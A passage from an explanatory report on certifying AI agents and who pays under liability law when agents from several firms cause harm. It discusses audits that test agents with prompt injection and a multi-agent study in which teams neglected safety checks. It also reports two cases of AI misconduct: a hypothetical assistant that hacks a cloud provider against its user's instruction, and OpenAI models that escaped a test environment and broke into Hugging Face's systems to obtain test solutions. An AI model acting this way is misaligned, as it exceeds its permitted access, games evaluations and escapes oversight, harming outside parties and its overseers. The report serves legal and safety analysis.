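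An auditor may examine the developer instead of the deployer. A could then learn something about the company that trained B's model, but not what limits B gave its agent.

### AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors to build insurance, audits and certification for agents. Its standard for deployed agents is AIUC-1. The version of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements, some optional, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

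An accredited auditor examines the firm's policies, records and technical settings. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes this as an audit of operational controls. AIUC tests how the agent behaves, reviews the auditor's findings and issues the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most firms.

AIUC-1 requires new outside tests at least every three months. Testers try to manipulate the agent, for example through prompt injection, and to make it produce harmful, invented or out-of-scope answers. They also check whether it uses its tools to take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. Schellman, another auditor, says certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells a customer-service agent.

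To meet the requirement on tool use, B would probably have to replace the spending limit in its agent's instructions with one that software enforces, and log every tool call. But AIUC-1 doesn't specify how high the limit may be, and it makes human approval of sensitive actions optional. B could therefore earn a certificate with a $1 million limit and no human review. A would have to read the audit report to learn B's limit and whether a human reviews its agent's actions.

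ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply for certification. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which the auditor first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then checks how well it works in practice.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
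|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | Particular agents | A firm's system for managing AI |
| Main evidence | Audit of controls and tests of the agent | Audit of documents and working practices |
| Who issues the certificate | AIUC | An accredited certification body |
| How long it lasts | 12 months, with tests at least quarterly | Three years, with annual upkeep |

In the bearings order, A would learn more about the agent it was dealing with from an AIUC-1 certificate, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might be better evidence of whether B would notice and correct a problem six months later.

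### How far a certificate lowers the risk

Suppose 20% of agents have lax risk controls, and 95% of strict agents and 30% of lax ones pass an audit, perhaps in some cases because lax firms tighten their controls just for the audit. Out of 1,000 agents, 760 strict ones and 60 lax ones would be certified, so 7.3% of certified agents (60 of 820) would be lax.

For a firm with a single counterparty, this is a large improvement on 20%. For a firm that deals with 40 certified counterparties, the chance of meeting at least one lax agent is:

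1 − (1 − 0.073)^40 ≈ 95%

The firm would deal with about three lax agents on average, compared with eight if it ignored certificates. Certification therefore does most to reduce losses that add up from deal to deal, such as short deliveries. It does much less when one careless counterparty can cause the whole loss, for example by leaking a customer list that all 40 counterparties hold. To cut the chance of dealing with at least one lax agent from 95% to 10%, the audit would have to pass only about 1% of lax agents.

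Certificates can also make it worthwhile to adopt good controls. In an earlier example, good controls at B were worth $153 a deal to A and cost B $60. About 93% of certified suppliers have good controls, compared with 22% of uncertified ones, so A would pay up to $108 more per deal to a certified supplier. Adopting the controls raises a supplier's chance of passing the audit from 30% to 95%, which is worth up to $70 a deal on average, just enough to cover the $60 cost. If the audit passed half of the suppliers without good controls, instead of 30%, the gain would be only $41, and suppliers would do better to seek certification without adopting the controls.

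### Why two certified agents may not be safe together

A and B could both pass a thorough audit and still interpret "deadline" differently or have conflicting controls, such as A's two-day review and B's 24-hour cancellation window.

Agents may also behave less safely in a group than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The agents could not do both, because catching that many cases would have cost at least $1,445 a patient.

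With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. A certifier could not have predicted the team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

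In the sepsis task, the main cause seems to have been that each agent kept to its own part of the work. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task. Something similar could happen in a bearings order if A's agent assumed that B's agent had checked the grade, while B's agent assumed that its supplier's agent had.

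Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document from the project manager with a safety lead that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it.

The experiment used cooperative teams of Claude models, so it does not measure what happens between competing firms. The remedy would be harder to apply between such firms, because firm A cannot authorize its agent to rewrite firm B's, and B would be unlikely to agree. A marketplace could take on part of the safety lead's role, for example by blocking an order when the two agents' terms do not match.

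### Testing agents jointly

No single firm can test the whole system, because it cannot inspect its counterparties' agents or run them in its own test environment. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. They recommend that a marketplace require its members to test their agents together in an isolated environment that resembles the real market, and to share the results.

Such a test could reproduce the failures in the bearings examples. The organisers might plant a hidden instruction in a supplier's catalogue, lower a buyer's spending limit halfway through a negotiation, or check whether both agents expect the goods on the same day. An audit of one agent could cover some of this but would miss problems that depend on how the other agent responds.

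A firm without access to joint tests can build imitation counterparties, perhaps from copies of its own agent. Reid and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on what the firm assumes about other agents. Copies of A's agent would all read "deadline" the same way, so testing with them would never reveal the disagreement with B.

Joint testing faces several obstacles. Agents built with different vendors' tools may not work in the same test environment. Some failures, such as deceptive bargaining and tacit collusion, arise only when agents have different goals, so a test in which all the agents cooperate would miss them. Firms may also hesitate to share results that reveal how their agents negotiate. Reid and colleagues found that methods for hosting many firms' agents over long periods were still under development.

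The number of combinations is another difficulty. A marketplace with 40 firms has 780 pairs of agents and 9,880 groups of three. Each time one firm changes its agent, 39 pairs need a new test. A marketplace could instead test each agent against a small, varied set of reference agents and save full joint tests for the largest traders. This would cost much less, but it could miss failures that occur only between two particular agents.

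### Barring uncertified agents

If certificates work reasonably well, a regulator might want to make them compulsory. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest that future rules could even make it illegal to transact with unverified, unregistered agents. A regulator could then punish misconduct by revoking an agent's credentials, which would shut it out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues do not specify what standard an agent would have to meet. A rule that required only registration would help to trace B's agent but would not improve its controls.

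Combining the certificate example with the earlier outbreak model gives a rough idea of how restricting trade to certified agents might reduce outbreaks. When all agents can trade, 20% are lax and an outbreak reaches 3.6 agents on average. If only certified agents could trade, 7.3% would be lax and an outbreak would reach about 1.8 agents on average.

The rule would also exclude 40 of the 800 strict agents, because the audit wrongly fails 5% of them. Some of the 180 excluded agents might keep trading with each other illegally. If they all did, more than three quarters of the agents in that market would be lax, and each compromised agent would compromise 1.9 others on average, so an outbreak there could keep growing. Whether the rule made the economy safer overall would depend on how many excluded agents stopped trading and how often the rest still dealt with certified firms.

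### Certificates that limit a platform's power

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use certification to protect agents from exclusion. They consider a user who lets an agent act in the user's account on a platform, as Perplexity's customers did on Amazon. If the platform can refuse any agent, it can wait until the agent's developer has invested in working with the platform, then demand a share of the profits or block the agent. Developers who foresee this invest less. If the user can always insist on using an agent, the developer may spend too little on safety because other people bear some of the harm.

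They propose a published risk limit as a compromise. A platform may refuse an agent that doesn't meet the limit, but it cannot refuse one that does merely because it is automated. The user must also have authorised the agent and be able to withdraw that permission. The agent loses its protection if it exceeds the permission or bypasses the platform's security.

In the illustrative model, an agent's risk is 0.15/(1 + 2i), where i is the developer's investment. The best limit is a risk of 0.0305, which the developer can meet by investing 1.96. The total benefit to all parties is then 9.86, compared with 8.78 when the platform decides and 8.99 when the user does. Certification outperforms both alternatives only if the limit is between 0.022 and 0.047. Below that range, certification costs too much or developers do not seek it. A limit above the range does little to reduce risk.

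Most of the improvement comes from higher output, which rises from 9.65 under user control to 11.52. The model treats spending on capability and safety as one investment, so a developer that meets the safety standard also gets a more capable agent. In practice, audit logs and access controls may make an agent safer without making it more capable, which would make the gain from certification smaller. The model is more useful for showing why the same standard should bind both sides than for estimating how much they would gain.

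In a dispute like Amazon's, such a rule would require the platform to show which condition the agent had not met. Zhang and Xu would add published standards, a right of appeal and regular updates, so that certification does not itself become a way to keep rivals out.

### Small firms, paid auditors and old certificates

Much of the cost of an audit does not depend on a firm's size. Suppose certification costs $20,000 a year. A supplier with 2,000 deals pays $10 a deal, but one with 100 deals pays $200, nearly twice the $108 that A would pay for a certificate. The small supplier would do better without one, even if its controls were excellent, and buyers would then treat it like the mostly lax suppliers that had failed the audit. Small firms could instead rent a certified agent from a vendor that locks the most important settings and spreads the cost of certification over many customers. Zhang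 and Xu also suggest targeted subsidies.

The firm under audit usually pays the auditor, so the auditor may fear losing customers if it fails too many firms. Firms can also look for a more lenient auditor. If a lax firm in the certificate example could try three auditors, with a 30% chance of passing each time, it would get a certificate 66% of the time. If strict firms could retry as well, lax agents would make up 14% of those certified instead of 7.3%. A public record of failed attempts would make this harder, and a marketplace could go further by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from members' fees.

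AIUC has several roles that may conflict. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, its staff help a firm find and fix gaps before certification, and AIUC then tests the agent and issues the certificate. The separate auditor checks the firm's controls, but AIUC runs the behavioural tests. *AIUC-1*, a March 2026 podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, presents insurance as a safeguard, because a tester that insures its results loses money if it passes a bad agent. Why You Should Join, a newsletter about start-ups, reports that AIUC prices its insurance on the basis of the audit. The argument for insurance as a safeguard is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself and whether the policy covers losses to counterparties such as A.

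AIUC discloses its commercial interest and recommends that firms be free to use equivalent methods. It also warns that reliance on a few certifiers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". In the certificate example, the 60 lax agents that passed might all share a weakness that the test missed, and an attacker who found it could exploit all 60.

A certificate can also go out of date long before it expires. AIUC lists changes that should trigger a new assessment, including a new model version, different instructions, additional tools, wider permissions and higher approval thresholds. It generally recommends retesting only what the change affects. Suppose a firm makes such changes at random, once every two months on average, and retests only on schedule. The chance that the agent has changed since its last test, at any given moment, is about 48% with quarterly tests and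 about 83% with annual tests.

An update to a popular model would affect thousands of certified agents on the same day, far more than a few certifiers could retest at once. B could keep running the old version until its agent was retested, if the developer still offered it, but B would miss any security fixes in the new one. If B updated immediately, it would have to tell A that the certificate no longer covered its agent.

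## Who pays under existing law

To be compensated, someone harmed by an agent has to find a firm that is legally responsible, because a certificate provides no compensation, even if it is up to date. This is hardest when agents from several firms contributed to the harm and the injured party had not dealt with any of those firms.

### A fire with three agents behind it

Suppose firm A buys 40 drums of cleaning solvent and has no room for them. A's agent asks firm B's agent to find heated storage, because the solvent thickens in the cold, and mentions that the solvent is flammable. B's agent passes the job to the agent of C, a warehouse, but B's booking form has no field for hazards, so C's agent never receives the warning. C's agent treats goods without a warning as harmless and assigns the drums a space beside a heater. A's agent accepts a confirmation that reads "40 drums, heated storage".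 The solvent catches fire, and the fire spreads to firm D's workshop next door, where it destroys machinery worth $80,000.

D's loss came from a combination of messages, none of which was dangerous on its own. Heated storage suits most goods, and the missing warning might have done no harm in a cold warehouse.

### What the contracts settle

D has no contract with A, B or C, so it can't sue under their contracts with each other. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports discussions by a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. The group considered contracts an efficient way to allocate risk in advance, but noted that outsiders generally can't enforce them.

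The contracts matter more once someone has paid D. If a court orders A to pay the $80,000 and B's terms cap B's liability at $1,000, A may recover little from B. The Singapore group worried that the stronger party at each step would disclaim responsibility, leaving the loss with whoever was too weak to refuse the terms. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act limits some disclaimers, but the group left open how much further the law should go.

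Contract law also decides whether a firm can escape a deal that its software made by mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trader's program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades were an obvious mistake, but Singapore's highest court held them binding. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program and found no knowledge of any mistake. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised an error.

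IMDA considers it an open question whether the majority's test applies to AI agents, which can make choices that no programmer thought about. If the test applies, a firm whose agent accepts an absurdly good price might keep the gain because no person knew about the price.

### Whether one firm answers for another's agent

Agency law binds a firm to what someone does with its authority. According to an article on Mondaq, actual authority can come from instructions or permission settings, while apparent authority depends on what the firm has led the other side to believe. If A had told C that B's agent could book storage for A, A would probably owe C the fee even if B's agent had exceeded its private instructions. If A had told C nothing, C would probably have a contract only with B.

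A firm can't avoid these rules by arguing that its software is a separate person. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* reports that a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

That customer had relied on what the chatbot told him, but D relied on nobody's statements, so apparent authority does not help it. D would need a rule that makes one firm pay for another's wrongs, as employers often must for their employees'.

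The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' acts is hard to apply to AI agents because an AI agent is not an employee. Anita Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that the law on AI agents assumes a single firm directing a single agent, and that the employer's rule fails when agents delegate between firms because no person authorised the particular chain of delegation. The lack of authorisation is a smaller obstacle, since an employer can be liable even for acts it forbade if the employee did them in the course of the job.

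The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a statement on AI harms under English law in July 2026. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it found no such liability for an AI system's acts as such. A firm that hires another firm is also not usually liable for the contractor's carelessness. Courts make exceptions for some especially dangerous work, which might include storing solvent, but otherwise D would have to show that A itself did something wrong.

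### Negligence and its limits

In a negligence claim, D must show that a firm owed it a duty of care, took too little care and so caused D's loss. D can most easily claim against C, because any warehouse operator can foresee that a fire might spread next door. Claiming against A is harder, since A did not choose C and may not even know where the drums are. The Singapore group had a similar doubt about the companies that build agents, because a duty to everyone an agent might harm could amount to a duty to the whole world.

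The agents' odd behaviour may not be a strong defence. IMDA explains that the legal test is generally whether a firm could foresee the type of harm, not the precise way it came about. Fire is a foreseeable result of mishandling solvent, even if nobody foresaw that a booking form would drop the warning.

Causation is also fairly simple, although three agents were involved. The fire would not have happened if A's agent had noticed that the confirmation lacked the warning, if B's agent had passed the warning on, or if C's agent had asked about hazards. Each omission was therefore a cause, and the law does not require D to prove that any one of them was the sole cause. D would have more trouble if it could not find out what the agents had told each other.

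Negligence law offers much less protection to people who lose only money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income lost after a gas leak drove residents away, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. If the fire closed the street and a café opposite lost $5,000 in sales, its claim would probably fail for the same reason.

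Many of the losses that agents cause are purely financial, such as the income a manufacturer loses when its production line stops because another firm's agent sold the same bearings twice. A firm that is party to the deal can usually rely on its contract, but a firm further down the supply chain may have no claim. A firm with lax controls can therefore be liable for much less than the harm it causes.

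### Weak controls when no standard is settled

Courts have not settled what risk controls a reasonable firm would give its agent. The Singapore group generally agreed that a firm would be in breach if it had insufficient safeguards in the areas it controls, but found it hard to say what level of safeguards would be sufficient.

The lack of an agreed industry standard gives a lax firm little protection, because courts have long judged carelessness without one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a US appeals court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires.

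The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a hazard field would cost B $0.20 a booking, and leaving it out leads to an $80,000 fire once in 100,000 bookings. The expected loss is $0.80 a booking, so B was careless to omit the field even if no competitor has one. If the fire happened only once in 500,000 bookings, the expected loss would be $0.16 a booking and B would not have been careless.

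Nobody has measured such rates for agents, so the formula will often give no clear answer. But some precautions cost far less than the losses they prevent. If a firm's payment system could enforce a spending limit at almost no cost, the firm would find it hard to justify putting that limit only in its agent's instructions.

Courts can also look at which precautions firms knew about. The joint advice from CISA and its partners, the AIUC-1 standard and a developer's own instructions would be useful evidence, but none would be decisive. The Mondaq article predicts that the standard of care will rise as practices mature, so giving agents autonomy with little oversight may later count as negligent even if it seems reasonable now. A firm that copies its competitors' settings this year and never revisits them is therefore taking both a legal and a practical risk.

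The standard also applies to a strict firm's choice of partner. If A knew that B's agent often dropped warnings, relying on it for solvent could be careless. If A had checked B's certificate and had no way to see the booking form, A would have a much better defence.

An injured firm's own controls also matter, because a court can reduce its compensation if its carelessness contributed to its loss. The Singapore group asked whether a company should have to guard against risks specific to agents if agents use its systems. Companies may be expected to do more as agents become common.

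### Product liability and component parts

In most US states, someone injured by a defective product can recover from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. D could argue that C's agent was defective because it read a blank warning as "not hazardous". A claimant could also argue that an agent lacked guardrails, did not require human approval for dangerous tasks or came without adequate warnings.

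D would first have to persuade the court that an agent is a product. The Mondaq article describes this as difficult because the law developed around physical goods. English law seems even less favourable, since Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon reports that the UKJT considers pure software unlikely to count as "goods". Even if the claim is available, D could bring it only against the developer that supplied C's agent, not against C for merely using it.

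The developer could then invoke the component-parts rule. A company that supplies a sound component is generally not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous whole, unless the company took a substantial part in the integration. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning and held that companies whose pumps and valves the US Navy had used with other companies' asbestos parts were not liable for the asbestos.

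C's developer could likewise argue that its agent worked well with properly labelled goods, and that B's missing warning created the danger. Srinivasan objects that this rule assumes someone chose the components in advance, whereas agents choose each other while they work. A court would have to decide whether the developer of A's agent had "assembled" a product from agents it had never heard of. This is Srinivasan's most convincing example, because the Navy decided how to combine the parts, while no person decided to combine A's, B's and C's agents.

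However, the rule protects only components that aren't defective. If reading blanks as "not hazardous" is unsafe in any warehouse, C's agent was defective on its own, so it doesn't matter who assembled the chain. The developer may be harder to identify when several parties have modified an open model, a problem experts raised at an October 2026 discussion in Washington (Keith, 2026, in *Panel*).

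### The EU's AI Act and Product Liability Directive

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties.

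If A, B and C each bought their agents, all three are deployers and the three developers are providers. The Act's duties apply to each system separately, so it does not make anyone responsible for checking that a warning from A's agent reaches C's intact. Booking storage is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so most of these duties would probably not apply. Regulators enforce the Act, and D could complain to one, but the Act gives D no right to compensation.

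Compensation is the job of the Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026. It covers AI systems that reach the market or go into service after that date, as IMDA notes. The Directive expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It helps claimants in four ways that matter for agents:

- A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence.
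- A court can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- The claimant can recover the whole loss from any one of several liable companies.
- A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

But D could not use the Directive, because only natural persons can claim under it and it doesn't cover property that its owner uses exclusively for work. If the fire also burned the furniture of a tenant living above the workshop, the tenant could claim for it. The Directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as those from late bearings or a bad price.

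Product liability applies much more easily to developers than to deployers. The hazard field was missing because of B's own setting, and B is not a manufacturer unless it built the agent or substantially modified it. Many of the differences between firms' controls come from such settings, and an injured party would still have to prove negligence in those cases.

Under the Directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable if the manufacturer of the main product fitted the component, or consented to someone else fitting or connecting it. It is unclear whether a developer "consents" to every agent that its own agent might contact, and courts have had no chance to decide.

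### One loss and several wrongdoers

Srinivasan sees proof as the greatest difficulty. Without a record of every handoff between agents, a claimant would struggle to show which agent caused the harm, and a court would have no basis for dividing the blame.

Courts have dealt with similar problems. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), two companies' pipelines broke at about the same time and polluted a man's lake, killing his fish. The companies had not acted together, and nobody could determine how much of the damage each had caused. The Texas Supreme Court let him sue either company for all of it.

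In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell who had fired it, so California's Supreme Court made each shooter liable unless that shooter could prove the pellet was not his. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, the same court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened.

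These cases answer part of Srinivasan's argument. The law allows for more than one wrongdoer, and courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to the people who hold the evidence. English law may be equally flexible. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT sees no reason in principle why a claimant could not rely on a firm's "material contribution" to an AI harm.

The older cases have limits. Both hunters had been careless, and the patient knew who had been in charge of him, whereas D may not know that B exists. D could sue C, which would have good reason to name B to share the blame, and B might then name A. But if B logs only completed orders, the court may never learn whether A's agent mentioned the hazard. Srinivasan is right that records matter, mostly because they show who was careless.

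D also needs a defendant that can pay. Suppose a court finds A 10% to blame, B 60% and C 30%, and B is insolvent. The table compares two rules, and assumes that under joint and several liability A and C split B's share in proportion to their own shares of the blame.

| Rule and situation | D receives | A finally pays | C finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm owes only its own share | $32,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
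| Joint and several liability | $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability, C also insolvent | $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 |

California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, including property damage, but not for pain and suffering. Many other US states have restricted it further. Where it applies, a firm with strict risk controls can end up paying the share of a firm with lax controls that has no money, even if the stricter firm was only slightly at fault.

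### What AB 316 bars and leaves open

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316 and in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. C therefore can't defend itself by showing that its agent chose the space beside the heater without any instruction.

This does not make C liable. D still has to prove its claim. C may still argue that its agent did not cause the fire or that nobody could have foreseen it, and may offer evidence that someone else was at fault.

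Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when three companies' agents interact. As the statute is worded, each company loses it if D sues that company over an agent it developed, modified or used. It is less clear whether A "used" C's agent, which A did not choose. But A has little need for the defence, because it can still blame B and C under the statute. AB 316 has no rule for dividing the loss among the companies.

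### When every firm took care

The Singapore group also considered a case in which perhaps nobody was careless. Alice asks her AI assistant to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight. She has told it to check with her before any high-impact action. The assistant needs her details, but the cloud service that stores them is down for maintenance. It records in its reasoning that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, then hacks the cloud provider's servers. The hack causes further downtime and exposes strangers' data, and some of those strangers suffer identity theft.

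The group looked at what each party controlled. The model's developer could train it to follow instructions and disclose its known weaknesses. The company that built the assistant could test it and give users a way to approve its actions. Alice could write careful instructions, but supervising the assistant constantly would be a heavy burden for an ordinary user.

If all the firms had acted reasonably, a negligence claim would fail and the victims would bear the loss. A court might also find hacking too remote a consequence of offering an assistant for everyday errands. Some members replied that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so unexpected behavior is foreseeable. According to the paper, this is probably not enough unless the claimant can point to a particular type of harm.

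Strict liability would compensate victims without proof of fault. Its supporters in the group wanted to spare victims a long technical dispute and suggested that one company could pay first and then recover money from the others. Opponents feared open-ended claims and pointed out that a developer that tested its agent thoroughly would face the same liability as one that did not. Possible compromises included capping the amount, restricting strict liability to high-risk uses, and limiting how many steps away from the agent a victim could be.

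The paper makes no recommendation. A majority thought existing common law could handle many cases, although claimants would face serious problems of cost and proof. The UKJT was more confident and concluded that English law needs no special regime for AI, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). Neither group's view binds a court.

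### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two months after the Singapore paper appeared, OpenAI's agents did something similar to a real company, Hugging Face. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the solutions to the test. They also got into four accounts at four other services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

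This case is simpler than the warehouse fire, because one company owned all the agents and has admitted they did it. It still raises the question of whether a firm must pay when its containment fails.

Hugging Face's most direct claim would be under laws against hacking. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) consider the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets victims sue for damages. They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks could count as reckless. They also cite a 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through other people's computers without further direction from him.

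But the Act's recklessness provision applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and then recklessly causes damage. OpenAI's staff did not ask the models to enter Hugging Face's systems, and no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI agent gains the access. The intrusion might also support intellectual property claims over the private code and data the models took, an issue Ritti (2026) raises in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*.

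A negligence claim would avoid the problem of intent. Hugging Face could argue that an intrusion is exactly the type of harm to expect from models told to practise hacking. To show breach, it could cite a heading in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, where OpenAI acknowledges that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Under Hand's formula, the burden of using a safeguard that a company already owns looks small.

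OpenAI could reply that it had to switch off the safeguards to measure what the models could do, and that it relied on isolation instead. That explains why it let the models attempt attacks during the test, but it is a weaker explanation for why no other system raised an alarm in time when the models left the test environment. OpenAI could also blame the maker of the outside software whose flaw helped the models escape, which AB 316 would allow.

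Citing other developers' practices might not help OpenAI much. After the incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems because of a configuration error. Two of those organisations had not noticed. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that even careful companies make such mistakes, but under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could equally conclude that the whole industry had been careless.

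Hugging Face has not tested any of this in court. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the company instead asked OpenAI for a full record of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for security research.

On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI from accessing computers without permission, through its agents or otherwise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the complaint relies on AB 316 and seeks no damages. The group was not hacked but claims the right to sue because it spent staff time and money responding, a claim OpenAI may challenge. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

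California's attorney general then sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that its practices are a public nuisance. The state wants the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In the complaint, the state calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges at least 80 other incidents (Grande, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

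Neither suit would compensate Hugging Face or the owners of the four accounts. Two of those accounts were only read, so their owners might have a valid complaint but almost no loss to recover.

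## Proposed liability rules and insurance

A negligence claim can fail because nobody kept records or because the careless firm has no money. Legal scholars and members of Congress have proposed new rules that would make it easier to recover losses in such cases. Liability rules also affect how many losses occur, because a firm that expects to pay for a loss has a reason to prevent it. When an agent is faulty, both the firm that runs it and the firm that relies on it can often help prevent losses.

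### What each rule leads two firms to do

In the 1980s, the economist Steven Shavell developed a standard way to compare liability rules. By this measure, the best rule is the one that leads self-interested parties to the lowest total of what both sides spend on precautions and the losses that still occur.

Suppose firm A buys parts from firm B all year. Without precautions, there is a 20% chance that B's agent sells A's parts to someone else, which stops A's production and causes a $100,000 loss. B can buy software that reserves stock for $6,000 a year. A can have an employee phone B to confirm each reservation, for $3,000 a year.

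| Precautions | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| A's calls | 12% | $12,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| B's software | 8% | $8,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| Both | 4% | $4,000 | $9,000 | $13,000 |

The firms do best jointly if both take care. If B never has to pay, it does not buy the software, and A makes the calls to protect itself.

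Under a negligence rule, B pays only if it lacked the software. The software costs $6,000 and removes an expected liability of at least $12,000, so B buys it. A then bears any loss that still occurs. The calls cost $3,000 and cut A's expected loss from $8,000 to $4,000, so A makes them.

Under strict liability, B pays for every loss. B still buys the software, but A gets full compensation whether or not it calls, so it skips the call and saves the $3,000. The law can restore A's incentive with a defence that denies A compensation if it failed to check.

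| Rule | B buys software | A makes calls | A's expected cost | B's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B never pays | No | Yes | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | $7,000 | $6,000 | $13,000 |
| Strict liability, no defence | Yes | No | $0 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Strict liability with the defence | Yes | Yes | $3,000 | $10,000 | $13,000 |

Negligence and strict liability with the defence lead to the same precautions but divide the cost differently. A and B can adjust their prices to reflect this, but a stranger such as D, whose workshop burned in the warehouse example, cannot. Shavell pointed out that when a careful firm decides how much business to do under a negligence rule, it can ignore the harm it still causes. Strict liability makes the firm count that harm, which is an argument for using it when agents injure strangers.

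### When the seller has little money or fault is hard to prove

Now suppose B has only $15,000 in assets, too little to cover most of any loss. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Under strict liability, going without the software costs B at most 20% of $15,000, or $3,000 a year, so B drops the software, as it does under negligence. A makes the calls because it would have to bear most of any loss, and the total cost is again $15,000.

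A negligence rule induces care in somewhat poorer firms than strict liability does. When A checks, B buys the software if it has more than $50,000 to lose under negligence, or more than $75,000 under strict liability. The threshold is lower under negligence because a careful firm owes nothing, whereas under strict liability it still pays for the remaining losses.

Poor evidence weakens a negligence rule in a similar way. If A can prove in only a fraction r of cases that B lacked the software, B expects to pay r × $12,000 for going without it. B buys the software only if r is above one half. Better records could therefore lead B to improve its controls without changing who is liable.

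### Dividing a loss among several firms

Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose among three ways to allocate a loss that several companies' agents helped cause: proportional fault, joint and several liability, or a presumption that the developer of the agent that organised the work is mainly responsible.

Under proportional fault, each firm pays its own share. This gives every solvent firm a reason to take care, and in the example with A and B it leads to the same precautions as negligence. But it gives a firm no reason to care whether its partners can pay.

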